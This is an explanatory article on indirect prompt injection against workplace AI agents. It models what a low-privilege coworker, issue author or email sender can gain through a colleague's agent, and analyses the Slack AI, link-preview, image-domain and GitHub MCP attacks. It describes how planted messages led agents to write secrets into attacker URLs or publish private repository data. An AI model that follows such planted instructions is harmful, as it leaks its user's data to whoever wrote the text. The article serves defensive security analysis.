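# Coworkers, issue authors and document senders as attackers on workplace AI agents

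## What a person with limited access can gain through someone else's agent

A workplace agent is a language model that can search an organisation's messages, files, tickets or code, and often act on them. It reads text that many people wrote, and it acts with the permissions of one of them or with its own. Someone with little access can therefore see or do more than their own account allows by writing something that a colleague's agent will read.

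Suppose Bob, an analyst, isn't allowed to open the salary file. He adds a paragraph to the meeting notes in his team's shared folder, asking any AI system that reads them to look up the salaries and add them to the notes. When his manager, Alice, asks her agent to summarise the notes, the agent reads Bob's paragraph, treats it as part of the task, opens the salary file with Alice's permissions and adds the figures to the notes. Bob finds them there without having logged in as Alice or bypassed any access controls.

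Bob is a low-privilege participant, someone with a legitimate account or posting right in a shared environment who may read and change only part of it. Alice is the invoking user, whose request starts the agent's run. The agent's authority is everything it can read and change during that run. The shared folder is the return path, the place or channel through which the attacker receives what the agent disclosed.

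### How the agent gets its text and its permissions

A language model can use a company's files only when software puts them into its input. The usual method is retrieval, which means searching stored content for items relevant to a request and adding them to the input. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on access control, describes how this works in an email assistant. The assistant converts each message and attachment into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the user's request in the same way, picks the few items whose lists are closest to the request's, and places those items ahead of the request in the model's input. Slack describes a similar sequence for the AI features in its messaging product, where ranking models find and sort the relevant messages before a language model uses them to write the answer.

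Agents with tools open files, read what comes back and choose a next step, sometimes dozens of times in a run. Many reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data, such as a GitHub account.

Access control lists, which record which people or groups may read or change an item, determine what the agent may open. Vendors commonly apply these lists to the person who asks. Microsoft's Copilot draws on documents, emails, calendars, chats and contacts, but, according to Microsoft, shows only data that the user has permission to view. Slack's AI search likewise never returns a result that its ordinary search would have withheld from that user.

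The rule works well against an employee who asks the assistant for files they aren't allowed to read, but it does not help with the meeting notes. The agent requested the salary file on Alice's behalf, and Alice may read that file, so the check passed. The check did not involve Bob, who wrote the request and would read the result.

Other agents use their own credentials. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, describes an assistant that serves developers across a company under company-wide credentials. A developer without access to a repository (a project's store of code) can ask the assistant for the repository's contents and may well get them. With this kind of agent, Bob can simply ask for what he wants without planting anything.

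### Why an agent follows text that its user did not write

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that an agent will read, so that it follows them as if its user had given them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing into the model. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that when a model retrieves content, an attacker can instead leave text where somebody else's model will find it. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat, then powered by GPT-4, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built.

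The hiding places that Greshake and colleagues list include most of the places where a modern office keeps or receives text. An attacker can send the text by email, or leave it on a web page, in a code repository or among the documents that a personal assistant searches, and wait. They also observed that the attacker may not have to script the steps, since a model given only a goal can often work out the rest. So Bob may not need to know where the salary file is.

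SQL injection attacks exploit a similar weakness in older software, where text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the text to the database separately from the command, so the database never executes it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that language models can't be fixed this way because they don't separate data from instructions. A model processes both as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one.

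Developers try to mark where text comes from by labeling each stretch of input, for example as user text or tool output, and they train the model to give the user's text more weight. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from differences caused by the labels.

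They then gave the model gpt-oss-20b a conversation about gardening in which every line was labelled as user text, but some lines were written in the style of the model's own reasoning. On average, the classifier gave the reasoning-style lines an 85% probability of being the model's reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style mattered far more than the label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion of this kind to 70% where it measured the most. If Bob's paragraph sounds like a request from Alice, the model is liable to process it as one.

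Better training might narrow the gap, but *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in one shared space, as today's transformers do, unless the architecture enforces a separation. Such a model could still resist most attempts, so the theorem doesn't show how often Bob would succeed.

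Even a clean separation would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can cause harm through the values an agent passes to its tools, even if the agent follows no outside instruction. For example, Bob could enter a false account number in a supplier's record, and Alice's agent could then pay an invoice to that account while following only Alice's instructions.

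Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user who lacked that permission named the file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler destroyed the billing records. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because engineers can repair such a compiler but cannot fully remove the confusion from a model.

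### Who can plant text, and where

A coworker with an account in the same workspace usually has the most options. According to Slack, every member of a workspace can see its ordinary public channels, but only members of a private channel can see that channel. A coworker can post in any channel open to them, add to shared documents and send direct messages. For the attack to work, an agent has to pick up that text. Under Slack's *search:read.public scope*, an AI app can search public channels that the person asking has never joined, as long as that person belongs to the workspace. Bob can post in a channel that Alice has never opened, and her agent may still retrieve his message when it answers her question. The Slack AI attack of 2024 relied on this, using a message in a public channel to expose data from a private one.

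*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests built around such an insider. The attacker can create files in locations shared with the victim but has no access to the victim's own accounts. In some tests, the attacker has also picked up three or four keywords about the victim's current task from ordinary office conversation.

An issue author on GitHub starts with less access. An issue is a note attached to a code repository, typically a bug report or feature request. According to GitHub's *Creating an issue*, anyone with read access can open one in a repository where issues are enabled. Since everybody can read a public repository, anybody with a GitHub account can usually write an issue there, and a maintainer's agent may read it. The GitHub MCP leak of 2025, in which a public issue exposed private repositories, started from this level of access. On 29 June 2026,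 GitHub (2026) gave repository administrators a setting they can turn on to restrict issue creation to collaborators with write access.

Press reports can mislead about the access an attacker starts with. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* attributes a leak from private repositories to "unauthenticated attackers", and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) uses the same word. Both articles also explain that the attacker posts an issue, which requires a GitHub account. In such reports, "unauthenticated" generally means only that the attacker, though logged in to GitHub, has no rights inside the organisation that owns the private repositories.

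Correspondents have the narrowest access. The adversary whom Bhatt and colleagues analyse can only send Alice an email and cannot read her mailbox or documents. A job applicant is in much the same position. In an example from David C, an applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening system to approve the candidate. This applicant wants to change the decision and needs no information back.

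Outside collaborators, such as a client's lawyer or a contractor, usually have more access than a correspondent but less than a coworker. They can share their own documents, and they can often read and edit a few of the organisation's. Microsoft notes that the permissions in its system include those an organisation gives to outsiders, for instance through shared channels in Teams, its chat product. Text from another company can therefore appear in the same channel as text from a colleague.

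### Working out what Bob can gain

The same analysis applies to all of these attackers and uses four sets. R_B is the set of items Bob can read, and W_B is the set he can write to. Writing includes adding something new, such as a message in somebody's inbox. R_G and W_G are the corresponding sets for the agent during the run, and together they make up its authority.

A person with limited access can learn information that someone else's agent can read and they can't, if the agent reads something they can write to and some of its output reaches them.

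Bob can make unauthorised changes to the items that are in W_G but not in W_B, provided that the agent reads something in W_B. He needs no return path, because the change itself is what he wants.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction, listing theft of another user's data and tampering with that data as separate attacks.

The table below applies this to five items in one office. Alice and her agent share a column because the agent runs with her permissions.

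| Item | Alice and her agent | Bob | What Bob can gain through the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary file | read, change | no access | its contents, and changes to it |
| Project budget | read, change | read | changes to it |
| Team folder | read, change | read, change | nothing new |
| Alice's inbox | read, change | add messages only | its contents |
| Staff handbook | read | read | nothing |

Bob can reach Alice's agent through the team folder and Alice's inbox, because he can write to both and the agent reads both. He can get information out through the team folder and the project budget, because the agent can write to both and he can read both. The budget is easy to overlook because Bob cannot edit it, but Alice's agent can leave the salary figures in a note on the second sheet, which Bob can open. The agent runs on Alice's permissions, so it cannot give Bob any access that Alice lacks.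 For example, he cannot use it to change the handbook, because Alice cannot edit the handbook either.

Suppose the administrator removes Bob from the team folder and hides the budget from him. The agent can no longer write to anything Bob can read, so the salaries stay secret if it also cannot send messages. But Bob can still email Alice, and an instruction in his email could get the agent to alter the salary file, the budget or the team folder, none of which he can now access himself. If the agent can also send mail, it could email Bob the salaries.

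The sets are coarse in places. Bob can add a message to Alice's inbox but cannot delete one, so a fuller table would separate adding from deleting and count deleting someone else's message as a gain. It would also have a row for access control lists. If the agent can edit the list for the salary file, it can add Bob's name once, and he can read the file from then on. Permission to share a file therefore works as a return path, even if the agent never sends Bob a message.

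R_G also has to include things that do not exist when the run starts. Yang and colleagues give the example of a confidential valuation that the agent assembles from protected files as it works. The attacker could not have found that valuation, or what Alice typed into her request, by searching the workspace beforehand. Yang and colleagues chose test goals that the attacker could not reach alone and had to pursue through the victim's agent.

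This is the most Bob can gain. Whether he gains it depends on whether the agent reads his planted instruction and whether it then carries out his goal, and researchers measure these separately. The exposure rate is the share of test runs in which the agent reads the instruction. In a large workspace, the agent may well miss it. Each task in *APEX-Harm*, for example, comes with between 115 and 328 files, and the agent opens only some of them. The attack success rate is the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. A low success rate can mean that the model resisted the instruction or that it never opened the file, and researchers need the exposure rate to distinguish the two.

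Two proposed rules would limit what Bob can gain through Alice's agent. Bhatt and colleagues want the system to check the permissions of everyone involved in an exchange before any content reaches the model. If Alice asks for a draft reply to Bob, the assistant may use only what both of them can read, unless Alice expressly agrees to more. Under that rule R_G contains nothing outside R_B, so Bob learns nothing he couldn't already read. They argue that the check should depend on who is asking, because the wording of a request cannot separate an honest one from a malicious one. Alice's own manager, for example, might ask for the same figure. The second rule, which David C takes from a discussion on X, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. That would shrink W_G as well as R_G, so it would also limit the changes Bob could make through the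 agent, which the first rule would not.

### The lethal trifecta, and a way out that stays inside

Many practitioners know a shorter version of the disclosure condition. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, warned against giving an agent three capabilities at once: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. He wrote that an attacker can trick an agent with all three into fetching the private data and sending it out. The trifecta is a very good quick test of a new tool, and it matches the analysis closely. Private data corresponds to the items in R_G that lie outside R_B, untrusted content to something in W_B that the agent reads, and external communication to the return path.

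Willison's description fits less well when the attacker is a colleague. His examples of communication are mostly links, web requests and other channels that lead out of the organisation, which an insider does not need. Yang and colleagues include a class of attacks with "internal goals", in which the agent puts protected information into a shared folder or calendar that the attacker can already open. No data leaves the company, so a filter on outgoing traffic would not catch it. Willison notes that vendors have usually responded to such attacks by blocking the particular route by which data got out. They can block a web request to a stranger's server without much loss, but blocking writes to the team folder would stop much of the work Alice wanted an agent for.

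Whether a document is "private" or "untrusted" also depends on who the attacker is and which data they want. The staff handbook is private from the public, but Bob, who can already read it, gains nothing by stealing it. Alice trusts the meeting notes because she knows everyone who edits them, but they are untrusted content where the salary file is concerned, because one of those editors isn't allowed to read that file. Anyone checking an agent therefore has to repeat the analysis for each kind of person who can write to what the agent reads, and the answer for Bob may differ from the answer for a contractor who shares the same folder.

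The trifecta also covers only data theft. An agent that cannot send anything to anyone can still overwrite the project budget by following instructions in an email. Bob needs only to get his text read by an agent that can write to files he can't edit.

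## Slack AI, 2024: a message in a public channel exposes a private one

In the summer of 2024, Slack AI answered questions about the messages in a workspace and showed each answer only to the person who had asked. It could not edit files or send messages on anyone's behalf, so a malicious colleague had no obvious way to obtain private data through it. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor on 20 August 2024, demonstrated that a link in the answer could send the data to the attacker.

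The attack worked without breaking any of the privacy rules Slack had designed into the feature. The feature searched only what the person asking could already read. Slack explained in April 2024 that it also did not store search answers on disk, and that it ran the language model on infrastructure it controlled so that the model's maker never received customers' messages.

### From a private note to the attacker's server

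In the demonstration, a developer and an attacker have accounts in the same workspace. The developer has saved an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another, in a private channel with no other members. According to PromptArmor, a message the developer sent to themselves would have been just as exposed.

The attacker creates a public channel, invites nobody and posts a single message there. The message starts with the name of the service the key belongs to, so that a search for the key will also find the message. In the rest of the message, the attacker instructs the model to answer with a fake error notice and a link for logging in again. The link leads to the attacker's server, and the instructions include replacing a placeholder word in the link's URL with the real key.

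Later, the developer asks Slack AI for the key. Slack AI retrieves the developer's own note and the attacker's message and places both in the model's input. The model follows the attacker's message, and the developer sees an error notice with a link to log in again. Slack AI wrote links in Markdown, a formatting language that separates a link's visible words from its address, so the developer would have to hover over the link to see the unfamiliar address with the key at the end.

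If the developer clicks, their browser requests that full address from the attacker's server. The server records the request in its log, and the attacker reads the key there.

The attacker didn't need to know the key, because it was already in the model's input and the planted message only had to instruct the model where to put it. According to PromptArmor, the attacker doesn't have to know what confidential data a channel holds either. They must guess roughly what people will ask about, since the attack works only if Slack AI retrieves the planted message. In the demonstration, the message named the service. PromptArmor suspected that vaguer wording might also work, because the developer's question also brought up messages about other API keys, but it did not demonstrate this. It also gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would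 have worked in a busy workspace.

### A public message that hardly anyone would see

The developer had never joined the attacker's channel, but Slack AI searched it because it was public, as Slack's ordinary search would have. Searching all public channels helps honest employees. For example, a new employee can find an answer that another team worked out two years ago in a channel the employee didn't know existed.

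A new public channel with one member also helped hide the attacker's message, because other people see such a channel only if they search for it. PromptArmor points out that large workspaces have so many channels that employees lose track even of those they belong to. Anyone in the company could read the message, but in practice Slack AI might be the only one to retrieve it.

Slack AI's citations should have revealed the attacker's message, because an answer is supposed to cite every message that contributed to it. But the answer with the malicious link cited only the developer's private channel. A developer who checked the citation would have found their own note and perhaps felt reassured. When PromptArmor ran an ordinary search for the key, the attacker's message was not on the first page of results, so the developer might have had to scroll through several pages to find it.

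Slack's decision not to store search answers protects privacy but makes this problem worse. Once the developer closes the answer, the link is gone, and a security team has little to examine unless the developer took a screenshot or still has the address in their browser history. The planted message stays in the public channel under the attacker's name, but an investigator would need a reason to look there.

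The software that assembles the model's input can log which messages it includes, whether or not the model cites them. That log would have led an investigator to the attacker's channel. Slack's *Securing the Agentic Enterprise* (2025) offers part of this record. During a security incident, administrators can look up who asked Slack's AI features what, which in this case would turn up the developer's innocent question. Slack also promised logs of what each outside assistant accesses through its MCP server, and those could point to the planted message. Citations remain optional, since Slack says an answer "may include" them.

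### The phishing variant and the arrival of files

In a second demonstration, PromptArmor used the same kind of hidden public channel for phishing rather than to take data from a private channel. The planted message mentioned a person, such as the victim's manager. When the victim asked Slack AI to summarise that person's messages for the day, the answer included a link to log in again that led to the attacker's site. An attacker could target an executive by naming someone whose messages the executive is likely to ask about.

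This time the citation pointed to the attacker's channel. PromptArmor concluded that the citations were "fairly stochastic", meaning they varied unpredictably from one answer to the next.

Slack AI read only messages until 14 August 2024, the day PromptArmor first reported the problem. From that date it could also draw on uploaded files and connected storage such as Google Drive, unless an administrator restricted this. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might no longer need a Slack account, because they could hide instructions in a PDF, for example as white text on a white page, and wait for an employee to download it and upload it to Slack.

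PromptArmor finished its tests before the change and never tried the attack with files, so it remained unclear whether Slack AI would have followed text in a PDF. PromptArmor considered success highly likely, a reasonable guess given how readily the model had followed a planted message. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* reports that the outlet asked Salesforce, Slack's owner, about files and received no answer to that question.

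### "Intended behavior"

PromptArmor first reported the problem to Slack on 14 August, and Slack asked for more information the next day. PromptArmor sent more videos and screenshots on the 15th and told Slack that it planned to publish because of the problem's severity and the new file feature. Slack asked another question on the 16th, which PromptArmor answered the same day. On 19 August, Slack replied that it had reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient. PromptArmor published the next day, explaining that customers needed to know which settings to turn off.

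In its 19 August reply about the first video, Slack argued that the information came from a public channel, as the answer's reference showed. It said all members can search and view public channels, whether or not they have joined them, and called this "intended behavior."

That was a correct description of search, but changing the search would not have removed the weakness. If Slack AI had ignored channels the developer hadn't joined, the attacker could have posted the same message in a channel the developer had joined. More people might have noticed it there, but the model would have received the same two pieces of text.

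Slack's reply defended the developer's right to read the attacker's public message. PromptArmor's complaint was that this message controlled what the model did with the developer's private one, producing an answer that could send the private text to a server the attacker chose. No permission in Slack gives one member that power over another member's channel. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, commented that the reply indicated Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

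The erratic citations may have contributed to the misunderstanding. Slack's mention of a "reference" suggests that the answer in the first video cited the public channel, and a reviewer who trusted that citation would naturally conclude that the secret had been public. The attack was also hard to explain. Willison, who had written about prompt injection for two years, called it a little hard to follow, and PromptArmor later updated its post to clarify which channels the attacker and the victim belonged to.

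Slack changed course once the post was public, and in a notice dated 21 August, Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch the day before. It said that "under very limited and specific circumstances" someone with an account in the same workspace could phish users for certain data, and it reported no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. A fuller statement in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages* says that the patch ensures attackers "cannot exploit this issue". Neither statement explains what Slack changed. It could have blocked links to unknown sites, altered the instructions to the model or filtered the retrieved messages, and these fixes would differ greatly in how well they stopped an attacker who reworded the message.

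The finding of no unauthorised access is somewhat reassuring, but less so than it would be after an ordinary break-in. The developer had permission to read everything Slack AI retrieved, and the developer's own browser sent out the key, so Slack's access records for a successful attack could look much like those for a normal search.

### Insiders were already a risk

Slack stressed that the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace, and SC Media called the attack "insider phishing". How much the AI adds is debatable, because a malicious employee can already copy every public channel and send colleagues convincing links. PromptArmor itself mentions earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, EA and Twitter.

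However, those abilities cover only the channels the employee can open. Without Slack AI, the attacker would have had to take over the developer's account or talk the developer into handing over the key. A conventional phishing page works only if the visitor types something in. With Slack AI, the model had already written the key into the link, so a single click sent it to the attacker, even if the developer then found the page suspicious and closed it. Slack's word "phish" describes the click accurately but leaves out this difference.

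The objection is stronger against the second demonstration. Any employee can send a colleague a link to a fake login page. Slack AI let the attacker deliver such a link without appearing as its sender, when the victim was expecting an answer from a tool they trusted. This makes the deception more likely to work, but it gives the attacker no access to private messages unless the victim enters a password.

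Slack was also right that the attack depended on several things. Somebody had to ask a matching question, Slack AI had to retrieve the planted message, the model had to follow it and the person had to click. Any single attempt might well fail. But leaving the message in place takes no further effort, and it can affect every employee who asks a matching question until someone finds and deletes it.

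The attacker could be a disgruntled employee or an intruder with a stolen password, since even the most junior employee's account can post in public channels. If PromptArmor was right about files, a complete outsider could also have carried out the attack by getting an employee to upload a document. Slack AI limited the damage to what the person asking could read. Anthropic's Claude Tag, an agent launched for Slack channels in 2026, instead acts under shared credentials that an administrator sets up, according to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026).

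### Links that leak without a click

The developer's last chance to stop the theft was to not click the link. Many chat products remove that chance by fetching links themselves. When someone posts a link in Slack, Slack's servers request the page and show a preview under the message, which developers call unfurling. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a 2024 post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, explains how this can leak data. Slack requests the complete address, so if planted text gets an agent to post a link to the attacker's server with a secret in the address, the preview request sends the secret there, possibly before anyone has read the message.

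PromptArmor's demonstration against Slack AI relied on a click and did not use link previews. The danger Rehberger describes applies to chatbots and other agents that post their output as Slack messages. Slack previews links in these messages by default, but developers can turn the previews off with two settings when their app posts a message.

A year later, Rehberger found that a widely used tool, Anthropic's reference Slack server for MCP, had left link previews on. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes what happened when an agent used it. Users can restrict the server to posting in one private channel. Many people would consider an agent with that restriction safe to leave unsupervised, since only the channel's members would see its posts.

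In Rehberger's test, a user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop assistant, to summarise a document and post the summary for the team. The document contained an instruction to put the latest message from a different channel into a link. Claude posted the link in the private channel, and when Slack fetched the preview, it sent the message to Rehberger's server. In a second test, invisible instructions in a source code file caused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to leak an API key from a developer's settings file in the same way.

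The restriction seemed to limit W_G, the set of items the agent could write to, to one channel that the attacker couldn't read. The preview feature extended W_G to any web server whose address the agent could put in a message.

Rehberger reported the flaw to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Anthropic archived the server two days later, but Rehberger could not tell whether his report was the reason. The archived server would not be patched, although people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces the vulnerability record in *CVE-2025-34072* (2025). The record lists a severity of 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger scored it 7.5.

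Agents in other chat apps have the same problem. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw, a popular agent that users can message on Telegram, was exposed under its default Telegram settings. Turning off link previews in OpenClaw's configuration file prevented this. PromptArmor would like chat companies to let customers turn off previews for individual channels, so that agents could work in channels where links don't load automatically.

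Images can leak data in the same way, because a browser or email program usually loads them automatically. Vendors often respond by allowing images only from approved sites, but Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes several cases in which attackers got around this restriction. One involved Agentforce, Salesforce's agent product. An attacker could plant text in an enquiry sent through a public sales form, and when an employee later asked the agent about that enquiry, its answer included an image whose address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce allowed images only from trusted domains, but the registration of one had expired, and researchers at Noma Security bought that domain and received the data. Salesforce then corrected the list of trusted domains and added a mechanism to stop the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

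Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a similar weakness in January 2026, although the domain still belonged to its rightful owner. Superhuman allowed images from Google's document site, which also hosts Google Forms. This approval extended to forms made by strangers, so an attacker could create one and use an image address to submit the contents of a victim's emails to it.

### What Slack has published since

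Slack now describes protections it calls AI Guardrails, which include URL filtering against phishing, checks on the format of the output, and "context engineering" to reduce the risk of prompt injection. Context engineering generally means choosing and arranging what goes into a model's input, but Slack doesn't explain what this involves in practice.

URL filtering is the measure that most directly addresses the 2024 attack. If Slack removes links to unknown sites from an answer, the link cannot leak the key even when the model has followed the attacker's message. How well this works depends on which addresses the filter allows, which Slack does not publish. OpenAI uses a related safeguard to stop its agents from leaking user data through the addresses they fetch, but warns that this safeguard does not make a web page's content trustworthy. Similarly, even if Slack blocked every outside link,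 a planted message could still get Slack AI to give a colleague a false answer.

A second protection, the content safety filter, seems less relevant to this attack than its description suggests. According to Slack's *AI Principles*, it checks users' queries for prompt injection before they reach features such as Slackbot and Search Answers. The developer's query in 2024 was a harmless request for their own key, and the hostile text arrived through retrieval, so a filter that examines only queries would have missed it. Administrators can set the filter to Maximum, Default or None, but Maximum differs from Default in also blocking attempts to profile employees, which would not have helped the developer.

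Slack noted in December 2025 that it also runs its models without outbound network access, which keeps a model from contacting an attacker's server directly. This would not have stopped the attack PromptArmor demonstrated, because the developer's browser made the request.

Companies on Slack's Enterprise plans can now exclude chosen channels from AI answers. If the developer's private channel had been excluded, Slack AI would have had no key to put in the link. But according to Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases and lists*, only owners and administrators can restrict a channel, and only if they belong to it. The developer in the demonstration was the only member of the channel that held the key. Unless the developer was an owner or administrator, someone in one of those roles would have had to join the channel before restricting it.

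## GitHub MCP, 2025: a public issue exposes private repositories

Slack AI could only answer questions, so the attacker had to wait for the developer to click a link. A coding agent on GitHub can also publish text, which removes the need for a click. *GitHub MCP Exploited*, published by the Zurich security company Invariant Labs on 26 May 2025, describes how a stranger could open one issue in a public repository and receive information from the owner's private ones.

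The agent in the demonstration used GitHub's official MCP server, a program that gives a language model tools for listing issues, reading files and proposing changes. The server connects to GitHub with an access token, a credential that lets software act as a particular user. The model can use the server's tools on any repository the token gives access to, even though it doesn't receive the token itself.

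### From the issue to the pull request

The user in the demonstration has one public repository, a simple version of Pac-Man, and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive information. A stranger opens an issue in the public repository that reads like a fan's suggestion. The stranger praises the project, complains that too few people know its author, and asks for a section about the author in the README, the introductory file on a repository's front page. The stranger suggests drawing on the READMEs of all the author's repositories, also asks for a list of the author's other projects, and adds that the author doesn't care about privacy.

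The issue refers to "all" the author's repositories without mentioning private ones, but an agent using the author's own token will see those too.

The user then asks Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. Claude reads the stranger's issue and opens the private repositories. It submits a write-up of what it finds to the game's repository as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. Rejecting it doesn't hide the text because, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* points out, everyone can see a pull request in a public repository even if the change never reaches the README. This one reveals the name of a private project, Jupiter Star, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

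Invariant called the planted text "relatively simplistic" and reported that many off-the-shelf prompt injection detectors also miss the attack. Hostile instructions are hard to spot in an issue because an issue is normally a request for work. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited* noted that Microsoft, GitHub's owner, promotes coding agents that are expected to treat issues as instructions. An agent that ignored every request from a stranger would be useless for this job, and the fan's suggestion differs from an honest one mainly in how much the agent would have to read.

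Invariant published one successful run and no success rate, so the demonstration doesn't show how often Claude 4 Opus would have done this. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, later looked for real attacks by searching about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agents for sorting issues, reviewing code or running tests, some of which start without a user's request.

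That count is a minimum, and the true number may be much higher. Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text, so they would have missed the fan's suggestion, which was in plain view.

### One token for every repository

GitHub's permissions give the stranger no access to Jupiter Star. R_B, the set of items the stranger can read, contains the game but none of the user's private repositories. W_B, the set they can write to, includes the game's issues. Because the agent used the user's token, the sets it could read and write to, R_G and W_G, both contained the game and the private repositories. The agent read the stranger's issue, then read files the stranger could not open, and wrote the result where the stranger could read it.

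Each of these steps passed GitHub's checks because the user may read their own private repositories and open a pull request in their own public one. GitHub checks each request separately, and it can't simply forbid copying from private repositories to public ones, because developers do that whenever they release private code.

Invariant called the weakness architectural rather than a flaw in the server's code, because the server had carried out valid requests from a user's agent. A different model or desktop program connected to the same server would be exposed to the same danger, and Invariant concluded that GitHub could not fix it alone by patching the server.

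In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison wrote that he had expected people to assemble the lethal trifecta by combining several MCP servers, but GitHub's server provided all three capabilities by itself. He admitted that he did not know the best fix.

Invariant calls the pattern a toxic agent flow, a harmful sequence of tool calls that an attacker triggers through indirect prompt injection. In this case, the agent listed the issues, read private files and created a pull request. Invariant distinguishes this from tool poisoning, which requires a compromised tool, because a toxic flow can occur even when every tool is trustworthy and works correctly.

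Such flows are hard to find by testing because an agent can combine its tools in so many ways. GitHub's two groups of tools for repositories and pull requests contain 27 tools, which gives 2^27, or about 134 million, possible combinations, even ignoring the order of the calls. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), by then part of the security company Snyk, released a preview of a scanner that builds a graph of the possible sequences of tool calls. It labels the tools by how far their content can be trusted, how sensitive it is and whether the tool could send data out, then looks for sequences that would let an attacker's text lead to a leak.

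The scanner can warn a user before anything goes wrong, but a warning means only that the sequence is possible. Almost any agent that reads public issues, works on private code and opens pull requests will allow such a sequence, and many developers want an agent that does all three.

### Would a narrower token have been enough?

Some readers objected to calling this a vulnerability. flyingpenguin's scathing blog post, *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, says the attack works only if the user gives the agent access to everything, keeps both public and private repositories, asks about issues that a stranger has tampered with, and turns off the approval prompts or clicks through them unread. The post recommends GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which have been available for years and can limit the agent to the repositories it needs.

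This objection is correct for the demonstration. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a fine-grained token can always read public repositories, but its owner can choose which other repositories it can access. If the token had covered only the game's repository, R_G would have contained nothing private, and Claude could have fully followed the stranger's request without revealing anything private. The stranger might still have got Claude to tamper with the game's code, if the token allowed changes to it.

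Invariant wrote in its post that tokens offer some protection but "often impose rigid constraints" on what an agent can do. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who wrote the post with Marco Milanta, agreed in the Hacker News discussion that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. But he said people want a general agent without having to grant it access one repository at a time, so they give it a broad token and trust the model.

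In its documentation, GitHub recommends fine-grained tokens whenever possible and warns that the older "classic" tokens give access to all of a user's personal repositories and every repository they can reach in their organisations. But GitHub also says that developers can't yet use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public project they don't belong to, to work in a repository as an outside collaborator, or to cover several organisations at once. Someone who maintains one project and contributes to others may therefore need a classic token for part of the work, and that token also gives access to their private repositories.

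Restricting an agent's access can also be inconvenient. One commenter in the discussion could easily imagine a developer giving up on GitHub's 20 or 30 separate permissions and creating a classic token that never expires. Another had set up a second GitHub account just to keep Google's coding agent, Jules, out of their other repositories. They had missed a settings page, pointed out in a reply, where Jules could be limited to chosen repositories.

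The objection is weakest when the task involves both public and private code. Suppose a company publishes a software library and uses it in a private product. A developer who wants an agent to update both must give it a token with access to both repositories, so an issue filed by a stranger on the library can again expose the product's code. No setting fixes this, because even the narrowest token that lets the agent do the work also lets it leak the private code.

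The critics had reason to question Invariant's motive, since it sells software for controlling agents and recommends that software in its post. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted the promotion and added that such tools are not a complete fix either. In January 2026, GitHub (2026) made its server automatically filter the available tools by the token's permissions. This helps people who already choose narrow tokens, but an agent with a classic token that has full access to repositories would still have the tools it used in the demonstration.

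### One repository per session

Invariant proposed leaving the broad token in place and restricting what the agent does with it. Its example rule limits an agent to one repository per session. A separate program monitors the agent's tool calls and blocks any call to a repository whose name or owner differs from that of the one accessed earlier in the session.

In the demonstration, Claude first listed the issues in the game's repository, so its attempt to open Jupiter Star would have failed. The program only compares names, so it doesn't need to recognise the stranger's text as hostile, and the stranger can't persuade it to make an exception. The user can still work on Jupiter Star by starting a new session, in which the stranger's issue is no longer in the model's input. The rule is therefore more flexible than a token for one repository, which the user would have to replace or edit each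 time they wanted to switch repositories.

Invariant says the rule maintains "full functionality within authorized boundaries", but those boundaries exclude a good deal of ordinary work. The agent could not change a library and then update the product that uses it, find which of a team's repositories still contain an outdated function, or copy a bug fix from a private repository to its public counterpart.

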